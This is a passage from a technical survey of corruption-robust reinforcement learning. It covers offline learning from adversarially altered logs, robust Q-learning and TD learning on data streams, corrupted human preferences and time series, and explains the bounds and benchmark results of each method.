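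Filtering can also change what the policy learns to do. *EasyPPO* (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters and a limit of 32,768 tokens per response. Experimenters often discard responses that hit such a limit because their rewards are unreliable. When these responses were removed from the training of both the policy and the critic, the model's completed responses improved, but the share it failed to complete approached 100%, because unfinished responses no longer counted against it. For example, a model that completes one response in ten, averaging 0.8 on those and zero on the rest, has a filtered average of 0.8 but a real average of 0.08. Training was most stable when the filter applied only to the policy and the critic still trained on all responses.

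FPG's practical version trains its critic on the filtered data, which makes sense because false rewards would corrupt the critic as well. But if the filter regularly removed a certain kind of clean step, it could cause the same distortion.

SEVER also requires a lot of memory, because it needs the gradient of every sample, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For a batch of 512 responses and a model of 9 billion parameters, that is about 4.6 trillion numbers per update, or 9 terabytes at two bytes each. Zhang and colleagues already identified memory as a problem for large networks in 2021. No published work appears to apply a SEVER-style filter to PPO or to language-model training with a guarantee against an adversary who controls a share of the episodes.

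## Filtering a fixed dataset of past decisions

FPG collects new episodes in every iteration and chooses where they start, but a learner with a fixed log can do neither. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who also designed FPG, study what such a learner can still achieve after an adversary inspects the log and replaces a share ε of its tuples (state, action, reward and next state) with arbitrary ones.

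### Working backwards through an episode

*Least-squares value iteration* (LSVI) estimates the Q-function for the last step of an episode, then works back to the first. For the recommender with two recommendations per visit, LSVI starts with the second, where it only has to predict the minutes of reading. It estimates 20 minutes for an absorbed user and 1 for a skimming user. It then labels each first recommendation with the minutes it earned plus the estimated value of the state that followed. An essay that earned half a minute gets the label 20.5 if it absorbed the user and 1.5 if it did not. These labels average 0.1 × 20.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 3.4, the correct Q-value.

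With many states, LSVI fits the labels by regression. Zhang and colleagues assume a *linear MDP*, in which the expected rewards and the transition probabilities are both linear in d known features. The expected label is then linear in the features too, whatever the value estimates for the next step are. Their robust version has five steps, for episodes of H steps:

1. Divide the log at random into H parts, one for each step of the episode.
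2. Set the value of every state after the last step to zero.
3. Starting with the last step, label each tuple in that step's part with its reward plus the estimated value of its next state, and fit the labels by robust regression.
4. Subtract a penalty from the fitted Q-values if the log has poor coverage, and clip the result to the possible range.
5. Take the highest Q-value in each state as its value, and repeat from step 3 for the step before.

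The adversary corrupts the dataset before the random split, so each part contains roughly the same share of outliers. The split also means that the regression is fit to different tuples from those used to estimate the values in its labels.

The theory allows any robust regression method with a guaranteed bound on its error. Zhang and colleagues cite the method of Pensia and colleagues, which filters the inputs first, as an example. The regression has to tolerate a lot of variation even in clean data. In the recommender example, the clean labels for essays have a standard deviation of 5.7 minutes, because one in ten is 19 minutes higher than the rest.

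### How the errors add up

As in Q-learning, errors at later steps carry over to earlier steps and add up. If an episode has 50 steps and each regression is off by up to 0.1, the learner may overestimate one policy by 5 and underestimate the best one by 5, so it can lose up to 10 by choosing the wrong one. In general, for episodes of H steps, the loss is at most 2H times the largest regression error.

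That error depends on coverage. Let ξ be the average squared component of the features in the direction where that average is smallest. With one feature per state-action pair, ξ is the share of tuples that belong to the least-recorded pair. With unlimited data and reward noise no larger than H, the loss is guaranteed to be at most of order H³ε/ξ. One factor of H comes from the size of the labels, one from accumulation over steps, and one from splitting the data.

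As in the analysis of FPG, ξ cannot exceed 1/d, so this bound is at best of order H³dε. With 50 steps and 100 features, it is informative only if ε is below about one tuple in 250,000, ignoring constants.

### The least-recorded pair

Some dependence on d is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues prove that every algorithm loses at least order dHε on some linear MDP with probability at least 1/4, however much data it has.

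Their proof uses one feature per state-action pair, so d is the number of pairs. Suppose there are 100 pairs, the log has a million tuples and ε is 0.1%. Some pair accounts for at most 1% of the log, or 10,000 tuples. Now consider two possible worlds with the same transitions:

- In world A, only one pair, the rival, ever pays. It gives a reward of 1 with probability 5%.
- In world B, the rival pays the same, but the least-recorded pair gives a reward of 1 with probability 10%.

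In world B, the least-recorded pair produces about 1,000 positive rewards in the log. The adversary may change 1,000 tuples, so it sets all these rewards to zero, and the log looks as if it came from world A. A learner that treats the log as clean chooses the rival and loses 0.05 per step in world B. A learner that treats it as corrupted chooses the least-recorded pair and loses 0.05 per step in world A. Choosing between them with equal probability loses 0.025 per step on average in both worlds. If the learner can reach either pair within ten steps and stay there for the remaining 40, the best policy earns 2 in world A and 4 in world B, and the learner falls short of that by at least 1 in one of the worlds.

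For general d and ε, the two probabilities are dε/2 and dε, which gives the order dHε. Once d reaches 1/ε, the adversary can rewrite every record of some pair in the log. The attack needs no false transitions, and it works even if the adversary knows only how often each pair appears in the log. Choosing those frequencies doesn't help the learner if it must choose them before learning anything about the MDP.

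The bounds for filtered means and for SEVER contain no such factor of d. They limit an error averaged over the clean distribution, where a pair with 1% of the data gets only 1% of the weight. But a policy can go to that pair and stay there, so its expected reward may depend entirely on the part of the log the adversary chose to corrupt. For online learners, the best lower bound known to Zhang and colleagues was of order Hε, without the factor of d.

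### A penalty for poor coverage

Most logs leave out many states and actions, which makes ξ zero and the first guarantee empty. LSVI is then unreliable even without an adversary, because it takes the highest Q-value in each state and so tends to pick actions whose values it has overestimated, often those with few records.

The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which subtracts from each Q-value a penalty at least as large as its possible error. The value estimate for the learner's own policy is then never too high. For any other policy, the estimate can be too low by at most twice the sum of the penalties along that policy's path. The learner's loss relative to a good policy therefore depends only on how well the log covers the states and actions the good policy visits.

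With corrupted data, the penalty has to allow for outliers as well as noise. With one feature per pair, the part due to outliers is roughly H√(ε/share), where "share" is the fraction of the log's tuples that belong to the pair. If ε = 1%, this is 0.2H for a pair with a quarter of the tuples and 0.5H for a pair with 4%. For a pair with 1%, it is H, the largest total reward an episode can earn, which is reasonable because all of that pair's tuples could be fake.

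Zhang and colleagues show that the resulting loss is of order H²d√(κε) relative to any policy the log covers. Here κ is the coverage ratio from the analysis of FPG, but it now compares that policy with the log. The policy need not be optimal, so if the log never records what the best policy would do, the learner can still compete with the best policy that the log does cover.

The upper bound grows with √ε, while the lower bound grows with ε. An older penalty of about Hε/share, where "share" is a pair's fraction of the log, is smaller for pairs whose share exceeds ε. But with general features, it can become very large when the log has little data in some direction. In a simulation with three features, a million samples and ε = 1%, neither penalty was tight at every level of coverage.

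### Weighting by uncertainty

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* obtains a linear dependence on corruption by using weights instead of a robust regression. It allows any class of functions for the Q-values, including non-linear ones, as long as the class contains the functions the backward steps produce. It measures corruption by ζ, the total amount by which the adversary shifts the expected labels over all steps and episodes.

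The algorithm weights each sample by how uncertain its prediction is. The uncertainty is high if two functions in the class can nearly agree on the rest of the log but still disagree a lot about this sample. Such a sample has a large influence on the fit, so the algorithm gives it less weight. The weight is 1 if the uncertainty is below a threshold α and α/uncertainty otherwise. Since the uncertainty also depends on the weights, the algorithm recomputes both until no weight changes by more than a factor of 2.

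With one feature per pair and α = 0.1, a record keeps its full weight if its pair has at least 100 records. Each record's weight falls to 1/4 if the pair has 25 records and to 1/25 if it has four. The weights do not change the average for any one pair, because all its records count equally, but they increase the penalty for rare pairs. When pairs share features, the weights also limit how far a few unusual records can pull the estimates for other pairs.

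Unlike a usual filter, this method sets weights from the states and actions, not the rewards, so a rare sample loses weight whether or not its reward looks suspicious. The proof only has to show that no sample has too much influence. With ordinary least squares, corruption widens the margin of error by order √ζ. The weights reduce this to αζ, which stays constant if α is proportional to 1/ζ.

For linear MDPs with n episodes and a total reward of at most 1 per episode, the loss due to corruption is of order dζ/n, which matches a lower bound adapted from the construction above. This result assumes that the log covers all directions about equally. Under weaker coverage, the loss is still proportional to ζ/n, but d is replaced by a coefficient that depends on how well the log covers the best policy.

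### Why the analyst has to know ε

Both the penalty and the weights require the amount of corruption, ε, as an input. With full coverage, the method of Zhang and colleagues needs no penalty, so it needs ε only if its regression does. They prove that, without full coverage, no algorithm can do well on both clean and corrupted logs unless it is told which kind it has.

Suppose a log contains 10,000 choices between two actions. It records action 1 only 100 times, always with a reward of 1, and action 2 the other 9,900 times, with an average reward of 0.5. There are two explanations:

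- Nobody has tampered with the log, and action 1 really does pay 1 every time.
- Action 1 always pays 0, and an adversary with ε = 1% changed all 100 of its rewards.

Any algorithm whose loss on clean data shrinks to zero as the log grows must eventually choose action 1, because the first explanation might be true. If the second is true, the algorithm loses 0.5 each time it chooses action 1, even though coverage of the best policy is nearly perfect, with 99% of the log about action 2, the better action.

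An algorithm that knew ε was 1% would choose action 2, whose average the adversary can shift by only about 0.01. If the log were clean, this choice would also lose 0.5, but the pessimistic guarantee allows for that loss because the best action would then have only 1% of the data and κ would be 100. A learner that knows ε therefore knows which of the two losses to risk. An online learner could instead try action 1 a few hundred more times.

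A practitioner who doesn't know ε can set an upper limit using what they know about how the log was collected, such as the share of records from unverified accounts. A limit that is too high makes the method more cautious than necessary. It also helps to run the method with several values of ε, since the exact value hardly matters if the chosen policy stays the same. If the policy changes, the records responsible for the change are the ones to check by hand or collect again.

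For uncertainty weighting, the 2023 paper suggests setting α in proportion to 1/√n. The loss then stays of the same order as on clean data as long as ζ is at most of order √n, or about 100 for 10,000 episodes. In its experiments, the paper treats α as a setting to tune. Tuning requires a trustworthy way to compare policies, such as a simulator or a small verified dataset. Testing the policies on more data from the same log would bring back the problem of the two actions.

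### More features than episodes

These bounds contain a factor of d, which makes them useless if there are more features than episodes. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) assumes that only s of the d features affect the rewards and transitions, though the learner doesn't know which. The adversary may now replace a share ε of the episodes.

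Pessimistic LSVI is hard to adapt to this case because its penalty has to cover the error at each state-action pair separately. The learner doesn't know which features matter, so it has to assume the worst set of features for each pair, and that set may differ between pairs. The penalties can then become so large that the guarantee is vacuous. The known analysis therefore fails, but the paper doesn't show that the algorithm must do badly.

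Tran and colleagues use an *actor-critic* method instead. The actor fixes a policy. The critic then searches for the lowest value of the starting state consistent with the log under that policy, and the actor shifts its policy towards actions with high estimates, as in NPG. Pessimism about the starting state is enough because the policy is fixed before the critic evaluates it. It would not be enough for LSVI, which chooses its policy after estimating the Q-values, so that policy would favor any state-action pair whose value was still too high.

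The loss due to corruption is of order H³√(κsε). With d = 10,000, s = 10 and ε = 1%, √(sε) is 0.32, while √(dε) would be 10. This result is consistent with the lower bound for linear MDPs, because the construction behind that bound needs a separate feature for every pair and so has no irrelevant features.

The method is too slow to use at this accuracy. A faster regression increases the bound to order H³√(κs) × ε^(1/4), raising the 0.32 to 1.0. The critic still has to search over sets of features, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for that search unless the log has full coverage. With full coverage, the whole method runs in polynomial time and has a loss of order H³s√ε/ξ.

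### Tests with random and adversarial corruption

The practical methods use neural networks and have been tested on logs from three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. To corrupt the logs, experimenters either add noise to some of the records (*random* corruption) or choose changes meant to do damage (*adversarial* corruption). They usually find the damaging changes by following the gradients of a value function trained beforehand.

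The 2023 paper's practical version of uncertainty weighting trains ten Q-networks and gives less weight to samples on which they disagree. It builds on MSG, an existing method that trains the same kind of ensemble without the weights. The weights raised the average score from 1,728 to 2,888 under random corruption of rewards or transitions, and from 439 to 1,537 under adversarial corruption. Much of the gain under adversarial corruption came from one HalfCheetah test, where the score rose from −87 to 4,144. Without that test, the weights nearly doubled the adversarial average.

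Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, start from *implicit Q-learning* (IQL), which had withstood corruption better than the other methods they tried. IQL learns a policy by imitating the actions in the log, with more weight on those that seem better than average for their state. Their version, Robust IQL (RIQL), makes three changes:

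- It rescales all states to a common mean and spread, so that features with large values do not dominate.
- It replaces the squared loss for the Q-function with the Huber loss. A false next state can give a sample the value of a completely unrelated state, and Yang and colleagues found that such corruption produced labels with very heavy tails.
- It trains several Q-functions and uses a low quantile of their estimates. Corrupted samples tend to cause more disagreement, so this lowers their estimated values. Standard IQL takes the smaller of two estimates, but with false next states this kept pushing the values down until they became hugely negative.

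The main tests corrupted the state, the action, the reward or the next state in 30% of the records. RIQL helped most when the next states were corrupted. On Hopper, it raised the score from IQL's 1.3 to 51.5 under random corruption and to 65.7 under adversarial corruption, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. When all four elements were corrupted together, removing the Huber loss hurt RIQL more than removing either of its other two changes.

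Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, change the training procedure instead of the loss. They use *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which moves a network's weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes in the weights have little effect on the loss. Xu and Chen suspected that corrupted data lead to solutions without this property. They applied SAM only to the network that estimates state values, because using it on the other networks alone made results worse.

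They also corrupted 30% of the data, but tested only false states and a mixture of false states, actions and rewards. The table gives average scores on the 0 to 100 scale. The two studies covered different kinds of corruption, so their scores can be compared only within each study.

| Study | Method | Random | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | IQL | 43.6 | 33.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | RIQL | 60.0 | 56.2 |
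| Xu and Chen | IQL | 34.5 | 22.5 |
| Xu and Chen | IQL with SAM | 44.4 | 36.0 |
| Xu and Chen | RIQL | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| Xu and Chen | RIQL with SAM | 39.5 | 40.1 |

SAM helped IQL in all 12 tests but made RIQL worse in four of 12, although Xu and Chen report consistent improvements. On Hopper under adversarial mixed corruption, SAM lowered RIQL's score from 60.4 to 49.8. Almost half of IQL's gain under adversarial corruption came from that test, where the score had a standard deviation of 28 over three runs. Xu and Chen also chose SAM's step size separately for each robot and each type of attack, which a practitioner may be unable to do.

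The adversary did not design its changes around the defence in any of these tests. The tests of RIQL used attacks computed from separately trained value functions, and the adversarial attack on rewards only reversed their sign. All these tests are more like the early tests of data sanitisation than the ones in which the adversary knew the filters.

The theory doesn't fill this gap. Yang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss of IQL without their three changes, and this bound grows with the square root of the average corruption per sample. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is informative only when the average corruption is below about one ten-thousandth of the largest reward, but the experiments corrupted 30% of the records.

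### Corrupted demonstrations

If the log records an expert's actions, a learner can copy them without estimating any values. This is *behaviour cloning*, ordinary supervised learning with the state as the input and the action as the label. A false action affects the policy in similar states, but it doesn't change the labels for earlier steps.

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, behaviour cloning lost only 0.4% of its average score under random corruption and 13.4% under adversarial corruption. These averages make cloning look safer than it is, because it ignores rewards and next states, so half of the attacks could not affect it. When the adversary changed the actions, its average score fell from 23.8 to 11.6, while RIQL scored 53.8. Cloning scored poorly even on clean data because the logs were not expert demonstrations.

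IQL can be seen as cloning with a soft filter on the demonstrations. It multiplies each record's weight by e^(β × advantage), where the *advantage* is the action's estimated Q-value minus the value of the state. For example, with β = 1, a state might have 90 genuine records of a good action with advantage 0.5 and 10 false records of a bad action with advantage −2. The filter reduces the false records' share of the weight from 10% to 0.9%.

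This filter relies on the rewards in the log. If the adversary also fakes the rewards so that the bad action seems to have an advantage of 2, that action's share rises to 33%, more than three times its share under plain cloning. An analyst who trusts the demonstrators more than the recorded rewards may do better with a filter that uses only states and actions.

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the factor of d in learning from rewards is also unavoidable in imitation. Their lower bound depends on hiding the rewards of a good action, but a learner that only copies an expert never uses rewards.

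### Corrupted human preferences

Some logs contain no rewards, only people's judgements about which of two episodes was better. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) let an adversary inspect such a log and change the verdict, the episodes or both in a share ε of the comparisons. They assume that if one episode is worth x more than the other, people prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is 95% for x = 3.

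Their first algorithm filters the comparisons twice. It represents each comparison by the difference between the two episodes' features, and rescales these differences using a robust estimate of their covariance. It then runs the spectral filter on the rescaled differences, without using the verdicts at this stage.

The second stage fits a reward model by *trimmed maximum likelihood*. Starting from a rough model, it keeps the 1 − ε share of comparisons whose verdicts are most likely under the model, refits the model to them, and repeats until the fit barely improves. The spectral filter has to come first because, as in linear regression, a comparison with extreme features could otherwise change the model so much that its false verdict became likely under the model.

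Trimming also removes honest disagreement. Suppose the model correctly gives one side a 95% chance of being preferred in each of 1,000 comparisons, and nobody has tampered with them. About 50 verdicts will favor the other side, and a filter set for ε = 5% will remove nearly all of them. Refitting the model to the remaining, almost unanimous verdicts would exaggerate the differences in reward.

Finally, the algorithm passes the learned rewards to robust LSVI, which uses a separate part of the log to find a policy. If the comparisons cover all directions in feature space, the bound on the loss due to corruption is almost proportional to ε, but it also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the features.

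With poorer coverage, several reward models may fit the comparisons almost equally well. Mandal and colleagues keep all of them and search for the one under which the best policy has the smallest advantage over a reference policy. They need to know how the best policy's value changes with the reward model, but robust LSVI returns only values. They therefore estimate the slope from differences between inexact values, and the bound rises to order ε^(1/4). The method can also take many runs of LSVI. For ten-step episodes, ten features and ε = 1%, the formula gives about 3 × 10^12 runs, ignoring constants.

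A new planning method avoids this by also returning the average features that its policy visits. In a linear MDP, the expected reward is the product of these averages and the reward weights, so the averages are the slope of the expected reward with respect to the weights. This improves the bound to order √ε, under a different assumption about coverage. Mandal and colleagues have tested their methods only in preliminary grid-world simulations, and they describe fine-tuning language models on corrupted preferences as a challenge for future work.

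## Filtering rewards and states in one continuing stream

Many learners update their estimates after every step of a process that never restarts, such as the control of a power grid, so they have neither a finished log nor separate episodes. ε is now the probability that an adversary falsifies the reward at any one step, independently of the other steps. The learner follows a fixed *behaviour policy* that tries every action in every state from time to time, so it keeps getting data on all of them no matter how wrong its estimates are.

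### How a false reward spreads

After each step, Q-learning changes one entry in its table, the Q-value of the current state and action:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × highest Q-value in the next state).

The step size α sets how far the entry moves. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* uses a similar update to estimate the values of states under one fixed policy, but with the next state's estimated value in place of its highest Q-value.

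With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, if all estimates are correct when a reward in state B arrives 1,000 too high, B's estimate rises by 100. If the process next moves from state A to B, A's estimate rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9, and later updates pass part of that error to the states that lead to A. Each later visit to B with a genuine reward removes a tenth of B's remaining error, so the error takes 22 such visits to fall below 10.

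If false rewards keep arriving, plain Q-learning converges to the Q-function for the corrupted average rewards, so its error never disappears. Maity and Mitra show this with a five-state example. In one state, action L gives a reward of 1 and action R gives −1. If 1% of the observed rewards are replaced with −199 for L and 199 for R, the averages become −1 and 1, and Q-learning learns to choose R.

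*Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) proves that an adversary can make TD learning converge to any values it chooses, however small the fraction ε of rewards it corrupts. With γ = 0.9 and a true reward of 1 at every step, every state has a value of 10. If the adversary changes one reward in a thousand to −1,999, the average reward becomes −1 and the estimate converges to −10.

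A running update cannot undo this, because it keeps only the current estimates, not the samples used to compute them. The robust versions store past rewards, filter them, and use the filtered average in the update.

### Estimating a mean from dependent samples

The filters for single numbers assume independent clean samples, but rewards in a stream depend on each other through the states. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning* adapts the median of means to such data by leaving out most of the rewards.

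The *mixing time* is the number of steps after which the probability of any event is within 1/4 of its long-run value, whatever the starting state. After ℓ mixing times, the probability is within 2^(−ℓ) of that value. For N samples and failure probability δ, the estimator keeps one sample in every τ, where τ is log₂(6N/δ) mixing times. It then divides the kept samples into buckets and takes the median of the bucket averages, as usual.

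With this spacing, each kept state is almost independent of the previous one, so treating the kept samples as fully independent in the proof adds only a little to the failure probability.

For 10 million steps, a mixing time of 10 steps and ε = δ = 1%, the estimator keeps every 325th sample. That leaves about 30,800 samples, which it divides into 5,447 buckets of five. The error is of order √ε + √(τ log(N/δ)/N), in units of the noise's standard deviation or the largest mean reward, whichever is larger. The first term is 0.1 and the second is 0.03.

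Dependence therefore makes the second term √τ times as large, as if there were only N/τ samples. Maity and Mitra note a similar increase in error for estimates from clean Markov data. The first term doesn't grow, because random corruption affects the same share of the kept samples as of the whole stream. But an adversary who could choose which steps to corrupt could falsify every kept sample by corrupting only 0.3% of the stream.

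### Robust-TD and rarely visited states

*Robust-TD*, from the same paper, estimates values that are linear in known features. One part of the TD update then depends only on the states. The other part is the reward multiplied by the current state's features, and only this part can be corrupted. Robust-TD replaces it with an estimate of its long-run average, applying the Markov estimator to each feature separately. Filtering the rewards alone would give the average reward without showing which states produce it.

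Up to problem-dependent factors, the mean squared error after T steps is of order 1/T + ε, so an error of order √ε remains however large T is. A lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid an error of order √ε/(1 − γ).

The upper bound also contains a factor of 1/ω². With one feature per state, ω is the share of time that the process spends in its least-visited state. Maity and Mitra don't know whether every algorithm needs such a factor, but Robust-TD does have trouble with rare states. In this setting, the series for a given state contains its reward when the process is there and zero otherwise. If the process spends less than about 13% of its time there, most buckets of five samples contain only zeros, so the median is zero and Robust-TD treats the state's reward as zero, even when no data are corrupted. More data barely help, because with ε = 1% the buckets never exceed eight samples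 under the formula.

### A separate list for every pair

*Robust Async-Q*, which Maity and Mitra presented at the ICML conference in 2026, avoids this problem by filtering the rewards of each state-action pair separately. "Async" refers to the fact that each step provides data on only one pair. At every step, the algorithm does the following:

1. Add the observed reward to the current pair's list.
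2. Compute the trimmed mean of that list.
3. If the result is further from zero than a threshold, replace it with zero.
4. Use it in place of the reward in the ordinary Q-learning update.

The threshold guards against rare failures of the trimmed mean, whose error bound holds only with high probability. Over millions of steps, a single failure could put an enormous number into the table. The threshold applies to the trimmed mean, so one extreme reward doesn't trigger it.

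During an initial burn-in period, the threshold is zero and the algorithm uses no rewards. Afterwards, the threshold starts high and shrinks as the lists grow, but it always stays above the largest possible mean reward. It has to be low enough to reject bad estimates without also rejecting good ones. With high probability, it rejects nothing after the burn-in.

Let λ be the share of steps that go to the least-visited pair. It plays the same role as coverage in a fixed log. With 100 pairs, λ = 0.001, 10 million steps and δ = 1%, the burn-in lasts about 1.6 million steps, during which the least-visited pair gets about 1,600 visits.

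Maity and Mitra prove that the largest error in any Q-value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, until a term of order √ε/(λ(1 − γ)) remains. They also prove that every algorithm has an error of at least order √ε/(1 − γ) on some problem, with probability at least 1/4. Both bounds are in units of the reward's standard deviation.

The lower bound comes from the same ambiguity as the one for single numbers, where the data looked the same whether the mean was 0.2 or 0. If that is the mean reward in a state that always leads back to itself, and γ = 0.99, the state's value is either 20 or 0. Any estimate is then off by at least 10 in one of the two cases.

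This ambiguity disappears if a pair's genuine reward is always the same number, as in many games. Once the list is long enough, more than half of its rewards are genuine and identical, so the list's median is exactly right and corruption leaves no lasting error.

The main theorem assumes that the states are independent draws from their long-run distribution. For a single continuing stream, the algorithm again keeps only one sample in every τ, which multiplies the shrinking part of the error by √τ but doesn't change the corruption term. The analyst has to know the mixing time, λ and an upper bound on ε. A variant doesn't need the scale of the rewards. Its threshold grows with time, for example in proportion to t, so it eventually exceeds the correct threshold whatever the scale is.

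### One update per epoch

The factor 1/λ in the corruption term may be unnecessary. Every step has the same probability of corruption, so the rarest pair's list should have about the same share of false rewards as any other. Judging by the step size, the factor may come from how the proof adds up errors. The rarest pair's Q-value changes in only a fraction λ of the steps, so the guaranteed rate at which old errors shrink is proportional to λ. If the proof allows for a new error at every step, the total is too large by a factor of 1/λ.

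*BR-Async-Q*, which Maity and Mitra published in July 2026, removes the factor by updating far less often. It also allows the adversary to falsify the next state that the learner observes, with a separate probability ε_Y. The algorithm divides the stream into epochs and does the following in each one:

1. Freeze the Q-table.
2. At each visit to a pair, record the reward and the highest frozen Q-value in the observed next state.
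3. At the end of the epoch, take the trimmed mean of each pair's rewards and clip it to a plausible range.
4. Clip the recorded next-state values to a known range and average them for each pair.
5. Move every Q-value part of the way towards its reward estimate plus γ times its next-state estimate.
6. Empty the lists.

Because the table is frozen, all the clean next-state values for a pair come from one distribution. If the table changed at every step, that distribution would change too. Updating all pairs together makes old errors shrink at the same rate for every pair, so λ no longer multiplies the corruption term.

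The table compares the bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The numbers in brackets are for λ = 0.001, γ = 0.9, ε = ε_Y = 1%, a billion steps and rewards on a scale of 1, so no true Q-value exceeds 10.

| Source of error | Robust Async-Q | BR-Async-Q | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited data | 1/(λ^1.5 (1 − γ)^2.5 √T) (316) | 1/(λ^0.5 (1 − γ)^2.5 √T) (0.3) | |
| False rewards | √ε/(λ(1 − γ)) (1,000) | √ε/(1 − γ) (1) | √ε/(1 − γ) (1) |
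| False next states | not covered | ε_Y/(1 − γ)² (1) | not given |

When only rewards are false, BR-Async-Q therefore has the best possible dependence on ε, γ and the noise. This result assumes that the adversary chooses the values of the false rewards but not when they occur, so it cannot target the rarest state-action pair.

The error from false next states is proportional to ε_Y instead of √ε_Y because the recorded values have a known range. The clipping in step 4 never changes a value, because a false next state must still be one of the MDP's states and the paper's proof shows that every frozen Q-value lies within the range. The ordinary average is safe because the clipped reward estimates keep the whole table bounded. However, each false value can be wrong by an amount of order 1/(1 − γ), and this error then accumulates over future steps. When γ increases from 0.9 to 0.99, the term for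 false next states grows by a factor of 100, while the term for false rewards grows by a factor of 10.

### Where the guarantee stops

BR-Async-Q needs every pair to appear often enough in every epoch. With 100 pairs and the values above, the theorem applies only after about 850 million steps. A billion steps would form 415 epochs of about 2.4 million steps each, and the algorithm must store every sample from the current epoch. It also needs a table with an entry for every pair, so it cannot yet use features or neural networks. The analyst must supply λ, the corruption levels and the scale of the rewards.

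The proof again assumes that the states are drawn independently. Maity and Mitra expect the same spacing method to extend it to a single stream, which is plausible for false rewards. The model fits a real stream less well for false next states, because the learner always sees its current state correctly. One step later it would see where the process had really gone and could correct the record. If the adversary could also falsify the current state, rewards would end up on the wrong lists, which the theorem doesn't allow for.

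The simulations used a grid world with γ = 0.5 and false rewards of −1,000,000 or −100,000,000, while genuine mean rewards were at most 10. False next states were random. Plain Q-learning failed, but BR-Async-Q came close to the true Q-values. Such extreme rewards are easy to filter, and the tests did not compare BR-Async-Q with Robust Async-Q or simple clipping. In one test, 20% of the data were false, a level at which the paper's formula for the trimming share gives more than 100%, so the theorem cannot explain the result.

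### When a false reading is also an input

A false reward corrupts one label, but a false reading in a time series does more damage because each reading is a label at one step and an input at later steps. In the simplest case, an *autoregressive* series of order d, each value is a weighted sum of the previous d values plus noise.

Suppose each value is half the previous one plus noise with standard deviation 1, and an analyst estimates the weight of 0.5 from 100 readings. If a sensor wrongly reports 100 once, the next reading is back near zero, and least squares gives a weight close to 0. If the series itself jumps to 100, the following values are near 50, 25 and 12.5, which closely fit the true weight. Bhatia, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient and Consistent Robust Time Series Analysis*, report that statisticians call the first an *additive* outlier and the second an *innovative*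 one, and consider the additive kind harder to handle.

Their method keeps suspect readings in the data. It alternates between estimating how much corruption has shifted each equation, with all but the largest shifts set to zero, and refitting the weights. They prove that the error vanishes as the series grows, provided that at most about n/(d log n) of the n readings are outliers. For n = 100,000 and d = 10, that is about 870, ignoring constants. The adversary must choose the times of the outliers without seeing the data. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, point out that the proof also seems to require the outliers to be independent of the noise.

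*RobustLDS* studies a *linear dynamical system*, in which the next state is a matrix A times the current state, plus Gaussian noise. An adversary falsifies a share ε of the recorded states. It picks the times without seeing the data but can then record any values. Each false state corrupts both the equation that predicts it and the one that uses it to predict the next state.

The natural filter would choose which states to keep and fit A only to consecutive pairs in which both states were kept. Finding the best choice is a hard combinatorial problem, so Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi try four approximations, none of which has a proven error bound. They do prove a bound for a different method, which discards any pair with a coordinate beyond a cutoff, then fits A together with a correction for each step, using a penalty that keeps most corrections at zero. Filters that remove samples repeatedly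 are difficult to use here because their proofs break when states depend on each other.

For states with n coordinates and a matrix A with k non-zero entries, the squared error is of order k/T + nε, up to logarithms. With n = 50 and ε = 2%, nε is 1. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi expect that a better analysis could replace ε with ε². The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows the sum of the absolute values of A's entries, that the effects of old noise die out, and that the stream has at least order k² steps.

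The experiments used k = 150 and streams of at most 800 steps, far fewer than k² = 22,500. The outliers were heavy-tailed random values at random times. Most of the methods clearly outperformed least squares, but one of the four approximations usually did no better than it. Another of the four, which filters both single states and consecutive pairs, was the most accurate when 10% of the states were false.

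### Telling a real change from corruption

All these methods assume that the environment stays the same. If it changes, the first genuine samples afterwards look like outliers. Suppose a state-action pair's rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and their mean jumps from 1 to 5 after 10,000 visits. With ε = 1%, the trimmed mean in Robust Async-Q clips at least 12% of the values at each end. The new rewards therefore have little effect until they make up 12% of the list, which takes more than 1,300 visits.

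A detector designed for such changes can react much sooner. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* studies independent samples whose mean jumps once, at an unknown time, while an adversary falsifies each sample with probability at most ε. Ignoring constant factors, the table gives the detection delay when the clean variance is 1, ε = 1%, the change comes after 10,000 samples and the probability of a false alarm is 1%.

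| Size of the jump | Samples needed after the change |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.1 | no reliable detection |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 4 | 5 |
| Above 10 | 3 |

The limit of 0.1 is √ε. Corruption can shift the apparent mean by about that much, so an adversary can fake or hide a smaller jump, however long the detector waits. Detecting even a very large jump takes three samples, because one or two extreme values could easily be false. The chance that any given three samples in a row are all false is one in a million, which keeps the chance of such a run in 10,000 samples near 1%.

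No theorem yet covers robust Q-learning combined with such a detector. BR-Async-Q might handle a change better than Robust Async-Q because it empties its lists after every epoch, but its guarantee assumes fixed rewards. An adversary who can choose which steps to corrupt could also exploit the detector. Three extreme false rewards in a row could set off an alarm, and if the learner then discarded its old rewards, it would have only the false ones left.

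## Learning while exploring: elimination and weighting instead of filtering

The streaming methods rely on a behaviour policy that keeps trying every action. Most learners choose their own actions, so a few false rewards can stop them from collecting the data that would have exposed the corruption. The methods below keep every sample. They either make the learner slower to eliminate an action or limit how much it learns from any one sample.

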